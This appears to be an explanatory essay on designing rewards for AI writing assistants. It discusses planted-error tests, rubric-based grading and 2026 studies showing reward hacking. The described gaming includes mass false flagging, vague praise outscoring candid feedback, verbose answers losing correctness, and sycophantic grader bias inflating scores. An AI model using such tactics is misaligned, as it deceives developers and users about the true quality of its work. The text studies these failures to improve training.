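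For the novel, a developer could turn the test with 20 planted continuity errors into a reward by giving the assistant 1 point for each error it finds. The assistant could then earn all 20 points by flagging every date, age and name in the book, but the writer would have to sort through perhaps 400 false alarms. If each false alarm subtracts 0.1 points, flagging everything scores 20 − 40 = −20, while finding 12 errors with 5 false alarms scores 11.5. The penalty fixes this problem, but the test still doesn't cover the middle third that drags, so an assistant trained only on planted errors would earn nothing for mentioning it.

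### Written criteria

To cover qualities such as pace, developers can have another model score each reply with a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use rubrics in which some criteria describe desirable features and others describe faults. The reward is

R = (weight of desirable features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight.

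Suppose a rubric for comments on a story gives 3 points each for discussing the pace, the characters and the ending, and 1 point for not misstating the plot. Candid comments that discuss only the slow middle third earn 3 points for pace and 1 for accuracy, so they score 4/10, or 0.4. Vague praise that mentions all three topics but misstates the ending scores 9/10, or 0.9. If the developer raises the weight on accuracy from 1 to 9, the candid comments score 12/18, or 0.67, and the praise scores 9/18, or 0.5.

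Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem in real training. They trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, then had three leading models judge the results. In the medical run with the better grader, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Change after training |
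|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that developers can list what an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. Their evidence for this is correlational, and they ran each kind of training only once. The judges were AI models, although their verdicts on individual criteria matched those of human experts about as well as experts match one another.

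A weak grader adds its own errors. When GPT-4o-mini applied the medical rubric, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the better grader, they rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. In the example of the novel, a grader might give full marks for "names two repetitive scenes and explains how to merge them" when the assistant had only named the scenes.

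Graders may also favour flattery. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and lists sycophancy among the biases. The developer sees only the total, so the average score could rise from 5 to 7 without revealing that true quality had fallen from 5 to 4.5 while bias had risen from 0 to 2.5.

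*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria at each step of training so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. This makes a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that are missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

A rubric is circular if its criteria use the writer's experience as the standard, as "the writer would be satisfied with this reply" does. The criterion "every statement about the plot is true" avoids this problem, but someone still has to explain why truth matters here. The reason could be that true comments deserve to be believed, that an editor's role requires them, or that they help the writer achieve something. Tests and rubrics can express such reasons as scores but can't replace them.

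The Qwen team nevertheless calls users "the most faithful verifiers", because users know what they wanted. Training on user feedback raised their model's score by 13.3 percentage points on one private coding test. They also consider this feedback fairly robust, since it reflects whether the result was useful. That is plausible for a program that crashes in front of its user, but less so for the script that saves empty backup files, because users would rate it well until a disk failed and they needed the backups.

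Users can also notice what a rubric leaves out. *The Verification Horizon* points out that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. The novelist may not know that she minds being rewritten until the assistant returns her ninth chapter in smoother prose that no longer sounds like her. Her dismay gives the developer reason to add a criterion about preserving the writer's voice. The developer can then apply it to every draft, including those of writers too flattered by the smoother prose to notice the change.
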